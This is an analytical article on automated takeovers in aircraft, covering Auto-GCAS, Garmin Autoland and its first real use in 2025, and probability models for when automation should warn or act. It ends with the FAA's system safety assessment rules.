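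Earlier on the same flight, the aircraft had flown about 200 feet above the desert at more than 520 knots, over power lines and around hills, without an unwanted pull-up. Such results matter because pilots can refuse to use the system, and it can't prevent collisions when it is switched off. Hobbs and Li cite a study of trust in automatic ground collision avoidance in which one pilot predicted that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

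A system that acts late has to manoeuvre violently. During a demonstration in 1998, a data cartridge larger than a videotape broke through the cover of its storage case, hit the canopy and landed between the two cockpits. Fighter pilots wear harnesses and helmets, and expect such forces. NLR reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have similar technology, but passengers would be a serious obstacle. An airliner limited to 2.5 g would lose about 1,250 feet levelling off from the same 30-degree dive, over two and a half times as much as the fighter. Its system would have to take over earlier, so it would interrupt more pilots who were about to recover by themselves. The Qantas injuries occurred within the aircraft's load limits, so even a correct recovery could hurt people who were not wearing seat belts.

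### What the testers changed about override

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override Auto-GCAS at any time. The team reconsidered after extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots. Mark Skoog's account of the tests showed that partial interference by the pilot could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

In one demonstration, the test pilot imitated an unconscious pilot by letting the nose drop out of a steep turn. The aircraft was descending at about 900 feet per second when the recovery began, and its lowest point was 280 feet above the minimum height. At that rate, a delay of 0.3 seconds would have used up 270 of those 280 feet, and a push in the wrong direction would have been worse.

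The lock-out that followed blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs but allowed extra pitch, because pulling harder helps once the wings are level, while rolling the wrong way does not. The pilot lost some control but kept the authority to change how control was shared, through the paddle switch and the 19-pound push.

The version in service also has what Lockheed Martin calls "a pilot override function". The company does not specify how much force the override takes (the 19-pound figure is from the test aircraft) or whether this version keeps the 1998 lock-out in roll and yaw. It does report that the student in the 2016 incident regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, so a pilot can evidently still add to the pitch command.

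Ending an automatic recovery is safe only if the pilot is right about the terrain. A pilot who is disoriented at night may feel that the aircraft is level when it is diving, and may mistake a correct recovery for a malfunction. The override works for this pilot just as it does for one who sees that the terrain map is wrong. Requiring the pilot to operate a switch deliberately reduces the risk of a reflexive override, but it doesn't stop a pilot who is confident and mistaken.

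### Thirteen pilots saved

Hobbs and Li credit Auto-GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since its introduction in autumn 2014. This is the latest published total, but it is probably too low for 2026, because Lockheed Martin gave the same figures when it still expected to start fitting the system to the F-35 in June 2019.

Even the old total exceeds the early forecast for lives saved. Around 2016, according to Airman Magazine, the Air Force expected Auto-GCAS to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. Counting a "save" requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is more convincing because the system activates late, when the pilot has very little time left to recover unaided.

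The total leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and takeovers that the pilot did not need, so it does not give a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collision deaths, but this figure was not measured. Test results are more informative about the manoeuvre itself. By the autumn of 2010, the developers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 560 pull-ups. But test crews chose the terrain and conditions, and could abort a run that went outside its limits.

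### Collision avoidance through the autopilot

Automatic takeovers in civil aircraft are gentler, and in some of them an autopilot is already flying when the emergency begins. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) lists TCAS, the airliner traffic system, among automatic systems for avoiding other aircraft. TCAS normally only advises the pilots, but on aircraft that connect it to the autopilot, such as some Airbus models, the avoidance maneuver is automatic.

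On these aircraft, an engaged autopilot automatically follows a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, flying at the vertical speed that TCAS requires. An earlier traffic alert gives the crew time to look for the other aircraft and prepare. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any point and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Otherwise, the autopilot stays engaged when the conflict is over and steers back towards its selected altitude. If the pilot is already flying by hand when TCAS issues the instruction, the autopilot does not engage.

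This is a mild form of takeover because the crew had already delegated the steering, and only the autopilot's target changes. It can save useful time. In the earlier example of an 11-second response to a 15-second warning, noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting took five seconds. An autopilot that responded at once would need only the six seconds of climbing, leaving a margin of nine seconds instead of four. It would also follow the advisory in the right direction, which one of the crews in the 2002 collision over Germany did not do. The pilot still has to resist the temptation to disconnect the autopilot when a controller has given the opposite instruction.

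Fighters have a more forceful equivalent, Auto ACAS, which automatically manoeuvres an aircraft to avoid another one. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed it and combined it with Auto-GCAS in a single system.

### From emergency descent to automatic landing

A loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate a crew without any violent movement to warn them. In October 1999 a Learjet crashed in South Dakota after its pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. Six people died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The NTSB found that a loss of pressurisation had incapacitated the pilots. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident directly inspired Garmin, a maker of cockpit equipment, to develop Emergency Autoland.

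When the cabin pressure falls too low, Garmin's automatic emergency descent uses the autopilot to take the aircraft down to thicker air. A pilot who is still alert can disconnect the autopilot and fly the descent. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that after the descent the system checks whether the pilot responds. The pilot continues the flight after responding, but if there is no response, Autoland begins.

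Anyone on board can also start Autoland by pressing a guarded button, or the system can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and prompt for a response. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, adds that it can monitor a pilot's inactivity. Once started, Autoland selects a runway, taking account of weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), the aircraft then follows a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down its engine, while automated messages inform controllers and passengers.

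The pilot can take back control from Autoland at any time. If nobody does, Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on the runway. EASA's AI levels do not apply to Autoland because it follows fixed rules, but it goes beyond the alert-based supervision of Level 3A because it can finish a flight with nobody supervising.

Autoland does this with considerable gaps in its information. It does not check notices of closed or shortened runways, cannot detect other aircraft and has no link to TCAS. It does not respond to instructions from controllers, so they have to move other traffic out of its way. To give them time, it waits 25 seconds after its first distress message before turning towards the airport. If it loses its satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight on until the signal returns. These weaknesses would be unacceptable in a routine landing system, but a passenger alone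 with an unconscious pilot has few alternatives.

### The first emergency landing, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it rapidly lost cabin pressure, according to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent function and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes an Autoland broadcast that announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed safely.

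Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said they chose to leave Autoland engaged because of cloud, mountains, icing and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. It added that they were ready to resume manual control if Autoland malfunctioned, and that they acted under their emergency powers in section 91.3.

Why Autoland started is less clear than why it stayed on. The operator said that both the emergency descent function and Autoland engaged when the cabin pressure fell below the safe level. But according to the FAA, Autoland follows an emergency descent only if the pilot does not respond to a check. The pilots may have missed the prompt while dealing with the emergency, or deliberately let it expire. The Air Current reports that Autoland can follow sustained use of the descent function, and that this apparently happened here. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA,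 NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying it was investigating. Until investigators publish findings, the account of the crew's reasoning depends on the operator, which has an interest in defending its pilots.

Those reasons are still plausible. If the pilots' oxygen supply had failed next, Autoland would already have been flying the aircraft to a runway. Cancelling it would have meant flying by hand in icing conditions near mountains, with masks on and an unexplained fault. But leaving Autoland on also limited the crew's use of the radio. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew explaining that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and another voice pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The airport tower treated the aircraft as having no radio.

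The operator called this arrangement "binary (all-or-nothing)". It suits the emergency Garmin had planned for, in which frightened passengers might press the wrong buttons. But two working pilots could have talked to the tower while Autoland flew, if the design had let them take back only the radio.

The approved flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partial incapacitation also qualifies. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes Autoland as a tool for other emergencies too. The manual is the more reliable source, so the Colorado crew probably needed their emergency authority to justify leaving Autoland on.

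This restriction matters for safety. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability than airliner landing systems need, because an aircraft without a conscious pilot is very likely to crash anyway. Two healthy pilots have a good chance of landing by themselves, so the system offers them a smaller benefit or possibly none. Autoland also can't perform a go-around, which the manual doesn't mention. A crew supervising the approach might have expected the system to abandon a bad landing, and would have had to notice the problem and take over close to the ground.

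The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. That would have given them more responsibility than ability, the mismatch Flemisch and colleagues warn against. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, said the company was learning from the event.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but its only recorded use in a real emergency was in Colorado (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). That success shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test. It gives almost no information about reliability, because a system that fails half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

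### False, late and unclear takeovers

The four functions differ most in what happens at the end.

| Function | Trigger | How the pilot can stop it | Hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | A predicted recovery would only just clear the ground | Paddle switch or 19-pound push on the 1998 test aircraft; an override function on aircraft in service | Automatic, once the aircraft is clear of the terrain |
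| TCAS manoeuvre flown by the autopilot | An instruction to climb or descend while the autopilot is engaged | Disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand | The autopilot resumes its earlier task |
| Garmin's automatic emergency descent | Low cabin pressure | Disconnect the autopilot | To a pilot who responds; otherwise Autoland starts |
| Garmin Autoland | Button, or no response after inactivity, erratic flying or an emergency descent | Deactivate it at any time | None in the air unless the pilot takes control; the flight ends on the runway |

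*False activation* means that the function takes over when it is not needed. The cause can be bad data, as on the Qantas A330, or a correct measurement that the system misinterprets. In Colorado the cabin pressure really had fallen, but Autoland broadcast a false conclusion about the pilots. Controllers closed the airport to other traffic and told at least one pilot to wait. A false takeover by Auto-GCAS could spoil an attack or break up a formation, and would make pilots more likely to switch the system off.

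*Late activation* leaves too little time or height for the manoeuvre to work. Auto-GCAS is especially vulnerable because its designers deliberately left little spare time. An error in the terrain map, the aircraft's position or its predicted performance can therefore make the recovery start too late to prevent a crash. Autoland has minutes to spare once it is flying, but it can still start too late if a pilot who is slowly losing consciousness keeps touching the controls and so appears active.

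*Unclear return of control* means that the automation has stopped flying the aircraft while the pilot still expects it to fly. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending a takeover. A *latched* function keeps control until the aircraft meets a set release condition, while an *unlatched* one returns control as soon as the aircraft is back in a safe state. Early release interrupts the pilot less, but the danger may return at once. During the 1998 flights, the system triggered a second fly-up for the next peak almost immediately after the aircraft cleared the first.

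The announcement "You got it!" lets a conscious pilot know who is flying, but it does not help an unconscious one, who gets back an aircraft that is safe only for the moment. The test version could also call "Power! Power!" when the aircraft was too slow to climb, but the pilot had to move the throttle. Garmin's check for a response after an emergency descent is a better safeguard for a pilot who may still be unconscious. But it detects only whether the pilot responds, and a healthy crew busy with masks, ice and mountains may not respond in time.

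## When a machine should act without the pilot's approval

Auto-GCAS and Garmin Autoland can both take control without the pilot's approval, and both let the pilot take it back. Many pilots and researchers go further and hold that a human should always have final authority, including over whether a takeover starts. Critics have used probability to argue that this rule would cause accidents in some emergencies.

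### The principle of final authority

The NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) proposed that designers treat automation as a tool for a human who remains in command. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, credits Billings and David Woods with a strict version of this principle, in which the human operator keeps final authority and only the human may decide when a task passes between person and machine. The pilot would then hold all the change authority, so Auto-GCAS breaks the principle by taking control on its own, even though the pilot can cancel it.

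Billings took the legal responsibility and authority of the pilot in command as an axiom and derived the other requirements from it. A pilot in command has to be involved in the operation, and therefore informed about it. The pilot also has to be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably enough for the pilot to notice when it departs from normal.

Billings's next reason was that nobody can foresee everything. He cited the engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City, a cargo door failure on a Boeing 747 and a fuselage failure on a Boeing 737 over Hawaii. People can reason under uncertainty and apply old experience to a new problem, whereas Billings thought computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood areas. That judgement about the computers of 1991 is a weak basis for limiting today's. But engineers can still test a function only in situations they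 have thought of or that their test methods happen to produce.

Machines also fail, and Billings warned that flight-critical computers were likely to do so in unpredictable ways and at unpredictable times. Inagaki lists hardware faults, software errors and bad data as causes, and adds that if a computer can take over by itself, pilots may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

Billings expected automation to do some things without the pilot's approval. Yaw dampers, which counter unwanted swings of the nose, already worked automatically on all jet aircraft, although pilots could switch them off. He also wanted automation to monitor pilots, because people, like machines, fail unpredictably, and he accepted that it must perform tasks too urgent for a person. Machines that only warn already had a good record. Crashes of controllable aircraft into terrain had fallen sharply since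 airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1975.

Inagaki quotes a 1988 objection by the engineer Rouse that the people who most need an automated aid have the least attention to spare for operating it. Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment, people who chose when to use automation managed their resources more efficiently. In others, having the choice helped less when the workload rose abruptly, and tired people often failed to switch on automation they were supposed to use.

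A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, strengthens the objection. The pilots of a Boeing 757 started to climb as soon as the ground proximity warning sounded, but they had left the speed brakes extended from their descent. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. Such a mechanism would act without approval, but it is easier to defend than a function that overrules the pilots, because it would help them do what they had just decided to do.

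### What the pilots' associations want

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, set out a joint position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* in December 2025. They say an AI system should present options to the pilot, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose an option, or none, and start any action. The pilot must be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output.

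These conditions would allow EASA's Level 1 and perhaps some of Level 2A, where the system carries out what the pilot has directed. They would rule out Level 2B, and therefore partial authority.

The best argument from the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA is about liability. If a pilot and an AI system share decisions, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result, and the associations expect that some people would then act to shift the blame instead of choosing the safest course. They want anyone who remains accountable to keep a matching degree of control, which is close to the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. The associations have an interest in keeping pilots necessary, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

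An earlier paper, the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, adds that automated systems often fail in new or ambiguous situations and that pilots act as a check on them. It attributes the Boeing 737 MAX accidents to automation that sidelined pilots' judgement and gave them too little information. IFALPA also wants pilots to be able to instantly override or disengage any system that affects the aircraft's path, speed or energy.

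Demanding options is reasonable when a crew is choosing a diversion airport, but it would be a bad rule for the last 15 seconds before a collision. TCAS, which is not an AI system, gives a single instruction because comparing alternatives takes time and the other aircraft is following a matching instruction.

ECA and IFALPA also say that an AI system should have no more authority than a normal aircraft system. That limit would still allow an AI system to take some actions without anyone's approval, because the envelope protections on an Airbus are normal aircraft systems and already do so.

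### Warning against action

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, responded to the principle with a probability model. All their cases involve cars. In one, the car ahead may brake suddenly while the driver behind is distracted. A computer checks the traffic and, if it finds danger, checks whether the driver is braking. If not, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

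| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U or S | The situation really is unsafe, or safe |
| "U" or "S", in quotation marks | The computer classifies the situation as unsafe, or safe |
| A or NA | The driver really is taking the necessary action, or is not |
| "A" or "NA", in quotation marks | The computer classifies the driver as acting, or not acting |
| IA | The driver initiates the action after a warning |

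P(x | y) is the probability of x when y is true, so P("U" | U) is the chance that the computer recognises a real danger. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(IA | warning)

The computer has to recognise the danger, recognise that the driver is not acting, and then get a response. If it brakes by itself, the last factor disappears:

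P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

Suppose that both detection terms are 0.99 and that a pilot heeds a warning 70 per cent of the time. Automatic action prevents the accident with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and a warning does so with a probability of 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69. In this model, action is always at least as good as a warning at preventing accidents, however good or bad the sensors are, because the probability that the pilot heeds the warning cannot exceed 1.

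The disadvantage of action appears when the situation is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing. The probability of a false intervention is then

P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA)

This is the same for both designs, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and reduces trust, whereas false braking may cause a rear-end collision.

The computer can also intervene when the driver is already responding. In a car, this only makes the braking somewhat stronger than the driver expected. It is more serious in an aircraft, because the pilot and the computer may choose different escape routes, one turning while the other climbs.

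Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false interventions by waiting for more information. But a later warning leaves the pilot less time to respond, so delay is a bigger problem for a system that only warns than for one that acts. Auto-GCAS, for example, waits until almost the last moment and would be of little use if it could only warn.

### When the cost of a false action matters

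Inagaki and Sheridan did not quantify how bad each outcome would be or estimate how often danger occurs. The following calculation extends their model using illustrative figures.

Let *p* be the probability that danger is present at a moment when the pilot is taking no action. Let *C* be the cost of an accident, and *K* the extra cost of a false action compared with a false warning. Action is the better choice when the additional accidents it prevents outweigh the additional harm from its mistakes:

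p × P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × (1 − P(IA | warning)) × C > (1 − p) × P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA) × K

The chance of correctly detecting an inactive pilot appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

K ÷ C < p × P("U" | U) × (1 − P(IA | warning)) ÷ ((1 − p) × P("U" | S))

If danger is present in 1 of 100,000 unattended moments and the other figures from the example stay the same, a million such moments give these results.

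| | False-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000,000 | False-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents that action prevents and a warning would not | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| False actions | About 1 | About 99 |
| Highest cost of a false action at which action is still better | About 3 accidents | About 0.03 accidents |

With the lower false-alarm probability, automatic action is better than a warning unless a false action does about three times as much harm as an accident, which is hard to imagine because a false action normally causes one accident at worst. With the higher probability, a warning is better if more than about one false action in 34 causes an accident, or if false actions do equivalent harm in other ways.

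The Qantas upset, which seriously injured 12 people and killed nobody, roughly illustrates the harm meant by 0.03 of an accident. If every false action were as harmful as that one, the 99 in the right-hand column would seriously injure about 1,190 people. If each prevented accident would have killed 300 people, action would save about 880 lives. Most people would probably accept that exchange on the totals alone, but they might hesitate on learning that the injured passengers had been in no danger until the computer acted.

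The threshold also depends on how often pilots heed warnings. At the higher false-alarm probability, it falls from 0.03 to 0.005 if pilots heed 95 per cent of warnings, and rises to 0.1 if they heed none. The same automatic function could therefore be justified for a fighter pilot, who may pass out in a turn and be unable to heed a warning, but not for two alert airline pilots.

Frequent false alarms can change how pilots respond. In the right-hand column, only about 9 per cent of the computer's interventions concern a real danger. Pilots who learned this might heed 40 per cent of warnings instead of 70, which would double the threshold to 0.06. Automatic action would then look better than warning, but only because the same poor detector had made the warnings less effective.

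A system can also combine a warning with automatic action. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a car that tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes if the driver responds too late. The early warning gives an alert person the chance to respond to a real danger or cancel a false alarm, and the system can still act for someone who is not alert. This is usually better than only warning or only acting, provided there is time for both steps.

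### Blocking an action or resisting it

In the braking case, the computer does what the driver has failed to do. Inagaki and Sheridan also analysed a case in which the computer stops a driver from changing lanes when the driver has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention, for instance from glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

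If the lane is not clear, the computer can warn the driver or use one of two kinds of protection, which correspond to hard and soft limits in an aircraft. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while. *Soft protection* makes the wheel stiffer, but the driver can overcome it with more force. If BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change, the chances of preventing the accident are

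hard: P("A" | A) × P("U" | U)

soft: P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(BO | soft protection)

The formula for warnings has the same form as the one for soft protection, so hard protection prevents at least as many accidents as the alternatives. With the earlier illustrative figures, hard protection would prevent 98 in 100 accidents and soft protection 69.

When the lane is clear, the computer may still classify it as unsafe and wrongly intervene. The probability of this is P("A" | A) × P("U" | S) under both hard and soft protection. In that case, hard protection prevents a proper lane change, while soft protection only makes it harder. Such errors may be difficult to reduce, because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single threshold suits every driver.

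Inagaki and Sheridan considered needless protection mostly harmless when the driver doesn't intend to change lanes, since someone who isn't steering won't feel the resistance. This reasoning doesn't apply to aircraft, because Airbus's angle-of-attack protection can move the elevators by itself, as it did on the Qantas flight.

People also respond differently to the two kinds of help. Inagaki and Sheridan cite driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though hard protection prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. They favour soft protection as one solution because the driver can take back authority.

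A similar extension of their model helps with the dispute over the 2.5 g limit. Suppose that mistakenly pulling past the limit and blocking a necessary pull both cause an accident. A hard limit stops every attempt, and a soft limit stops 70 per cent of the mistaken ones. If pilots who are right always push through the soft limit, the hard limit is better only when more than 77 per cent of attempts are mistakes. If the resistance deters pilots who are right as often as those who are wrong, this threshold falls to 50 per cent. The true share of mistakes is hard to measure because airline pilots rarely come near 2.5 g.

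### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki had already applied probability to a decision in the cockpit. When an engine fails during the take-off run, the standard rule depends on V1, a speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off on the remaining power and return to land.

Code7700's *V1*, a guide for pilots, explains that V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, so the pilot should begin thinking about stopping before then. According to Inagaki, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 240 feet of runway every second.

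Inagaki's model allows for several errors. The sensor may give a false alert. The pilot may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, or may hesitate over whether to believe the alert. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then calculated the expected loss after an alert with the pilot or the computer in charge, and found that the better choice changes as the aircraft accelerates:

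- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, the choice depends on the situation.

Inagaki concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision to reject a takeoff nor always leave it to the pilot. A short hesitation matters little at low speed, when plenty of runway remains, but near V1 it can turn a safe stop into an overrun.

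A less drastic remedy is to give the pilot a better display. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message when there is little time to decide. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But according to Inagaki, decisions were still less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

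The "Go" message also leaves the pilot with less authority in practice than they formally have, because most pilots would presumably follow it if they had only a second to respond. If an AI system produced the message, it would be the kind of fixed outcome that ECA and IFALPA oppose.

Designers already withhold some warnings from pilots during take-off. If an engine catches fire, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after V1. A computer that decided by itself whether to continue or abandon the take-off would need data on much more than engine failure. Continuing on one engine might be the correct response to the failure, but the computer might not detect a vehicle on the runway ahead.

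### Errors that happen together

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities because they assume that the computer's check of the situation and its check of the driver fail independently. That assumption is plausible in a car, where one check may use radar and the other the brake pedal, but in an aircraft both checks may depend on the same computer, power supply or data.

The independence assumption has little effect on the main comparison. If each check works 99 per cent of the time, the chance that both work is 98.01 per cent if their failures are independent, and between 98 and 99 per cent however their failures are related. The probability of a false intervention cannot exceed P("U" | S), so it is at most about 1 per cent higher than the formula gives.

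Independence matters much more when an error requires two unlikely failures at once. In the lane-change case, Inagaki and Sheridan treat as negligible the chance that the computer falsely detects both a lane change and a car in the next lane. If those failures have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 and are independent, they will occur together one time in a million. If one fault causes both, they could occur together 100 times as often.

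Backup sensors raise the same problem. Suppose an automatic function acts only when two sensors agree, and each gives a false reading once in 1,000 moments. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about once in a million moments. If 1 per cent of each sensor's errors also affect the other, both are wrong about 11 times in a million, and the threshold in the cost calculation falls from about 3 accidents to 0.27. The function would still often be worth having, but the rest of the estimate would have far less margin for error.

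Errors can also cluster in time, as they did on the Qantas flight. Once the first false reading had appeared, a crew could learn little about the risk from an average rate per million moments.

### Trust, reliance and surprise

The formula for a warning counts the accident as prevented once the driver begins the right action, but pilots may respond too late or do the wrong thing, as most did at first in the surprise stall experiment. The formula for automatic action can also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that the machine carries out its manoeuvre properly and that the manoeuvre works. These assumptions are more realistic for a car braking than for an aircraft recovering near a mountain.

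The probabilities also stay fixed, although people change their habits when they get a new safety system. Inagaki distinguishes *overtrust*, which is wrongly concluding that a system is trustworthy, from *overreliance*, which is choosing to depend on it as a result. Inagaki reports that manufacturers in Japan offered automatic emergency braking as a way to reduce the damage in a collision rather than prevent one, because regulators feared that drivers would over-rely on it and stop paying attention.

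Inagaki doubts that the fear of overreliance applies fully to emergency systems. A driver who relies on cruise control gains time to relax or look for a turning. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so relying on it frees no useful time, and the driver cannot correct it if it doesn't work as expected. Most drivers would not risk their lives for so little benefit. The argument is weaker for a pilot who relies on an emergency system throughout a flight and so checks the instruments less often.

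Warnings can also lead to overreliance. Billings described take-off accidents at Detroit and Dallas in which the crews apparently had not checked the aircraft's configuration and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. He suspected that having a usually reliable backup had changed how the crews behaved. The risk of overreliance is therefore not always a reason to prefer a warning over automatic action.

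A takeover can also leave the pilot less able to fly afterwards. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators perform several tasks at once on a computer, and automation took over some of the work when their load became too high. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to accept the help, and in others the system imposed it. When they had a choice, they understood the situation better across the changes of control and trusted the automation more appropriately.

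In the same experiment, displays that explained what the automation was doing and why increased the aviators' workload, and the best overall combination was a simple display with voluntary handovers. ECA and IFALPA want both choice and explanation, but the findings support only choice, at least for busy periods. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight.

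Their aviators were managing a heavy workload, not escaping a collision. In an emergency that leaves two seconds to respond, a system that waits for consent may act too late. The loss of awareness after a forced takeover then adds to *K*, and designers can reduce that loss by making clear to the pilot what the system did and who is flying now.

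## How authority changes the safety assessment

An automated function can malfunction whether it warns the pilot, resists the pilot or acts alone. Section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness standards and its European counterpart, CS 25.1309, require an airliner's manufacturer to show, before the aircraft enters service, that each malfunction is rare enough given the harm it could do. Both apply to *failure conditions*, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. An elevator that moves without a command is a failure condition, whether the cause is a sensor, a computer or a wire.

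### Severity and probability

Engineers list what each function does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, in each phase of flight. They then put every failure condition into a severity class. The class sets the highest probability that the regulator will accept. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on meeting section 25.1309, gives these classes and figures:

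| Class | Effect on the aircraft and occupants | Effect on the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too much work or distress to perform their tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
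| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure condition with no effect on safety has no limit. The limits for the other classes are orders of magnitude, and in the two worst classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit. They are also averages. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the whole fleet's life by the fleet's total flying hours.

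Averaging risk over a whole flight could hide the danger of a function that matters only briefly. Suppose an automatic landing function has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a crash on each ten-hour flight. Averaged over ten hours, that risk would just meet the limit for catastrophic failures. The FAA doesn't allow this averaging for failures confined to one phase of flight. It has manufacturers divide the risk per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so this function would exceed the limit by a factor of ten.

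The figure of one in a billion comes from work on Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, would have ten times the intended total. The FAA has kept the figure because it considers the safety of aircraft in service acceptable, but it does not treat the figure as a forecast of the accident rate.

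A low calculated probability of failure is not enough to show that a system is safe. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. Even a probability of one in a billion counts for little if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Probabilities work best for hardware that breaks at a known rate. A mistake in a specification or a program has no such rate, so regulators require more rigorous development where the possible harm is greater. The usual assurance levels are A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Reclassifying a failure condition from catastrophic to major therefore relaxes the probability limit by a factor of 10,000, removes the ban on single failures and lowers the usual assurance level from A to C.

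### The 2024 revision

In *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the FAA proposed updating the American rule. The final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024. It replaced criteria from 1970, when aircraft systems were much less integrated. The new rule adds a separate hazardous class, which manufacturers already used in practice, and expressly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

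The largest change concerns *latent failures*, which nobody detects when they occur. A backup that has silently failed can leave an aircraft one further failure from a crash. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer now has to show that:

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- with the hidden failure present, the remaining risk is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour; and
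- the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

EASA had adopted similar limits in January 2020. Nearly every organisation that commented asked the FAA to bring its rule closer to the European one, and the FAA did so in its final text. Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators also asked for the rule to state that pilots must get information about unsafe conditions early enough to act on it, and the FAA added the words "in a timely manner".

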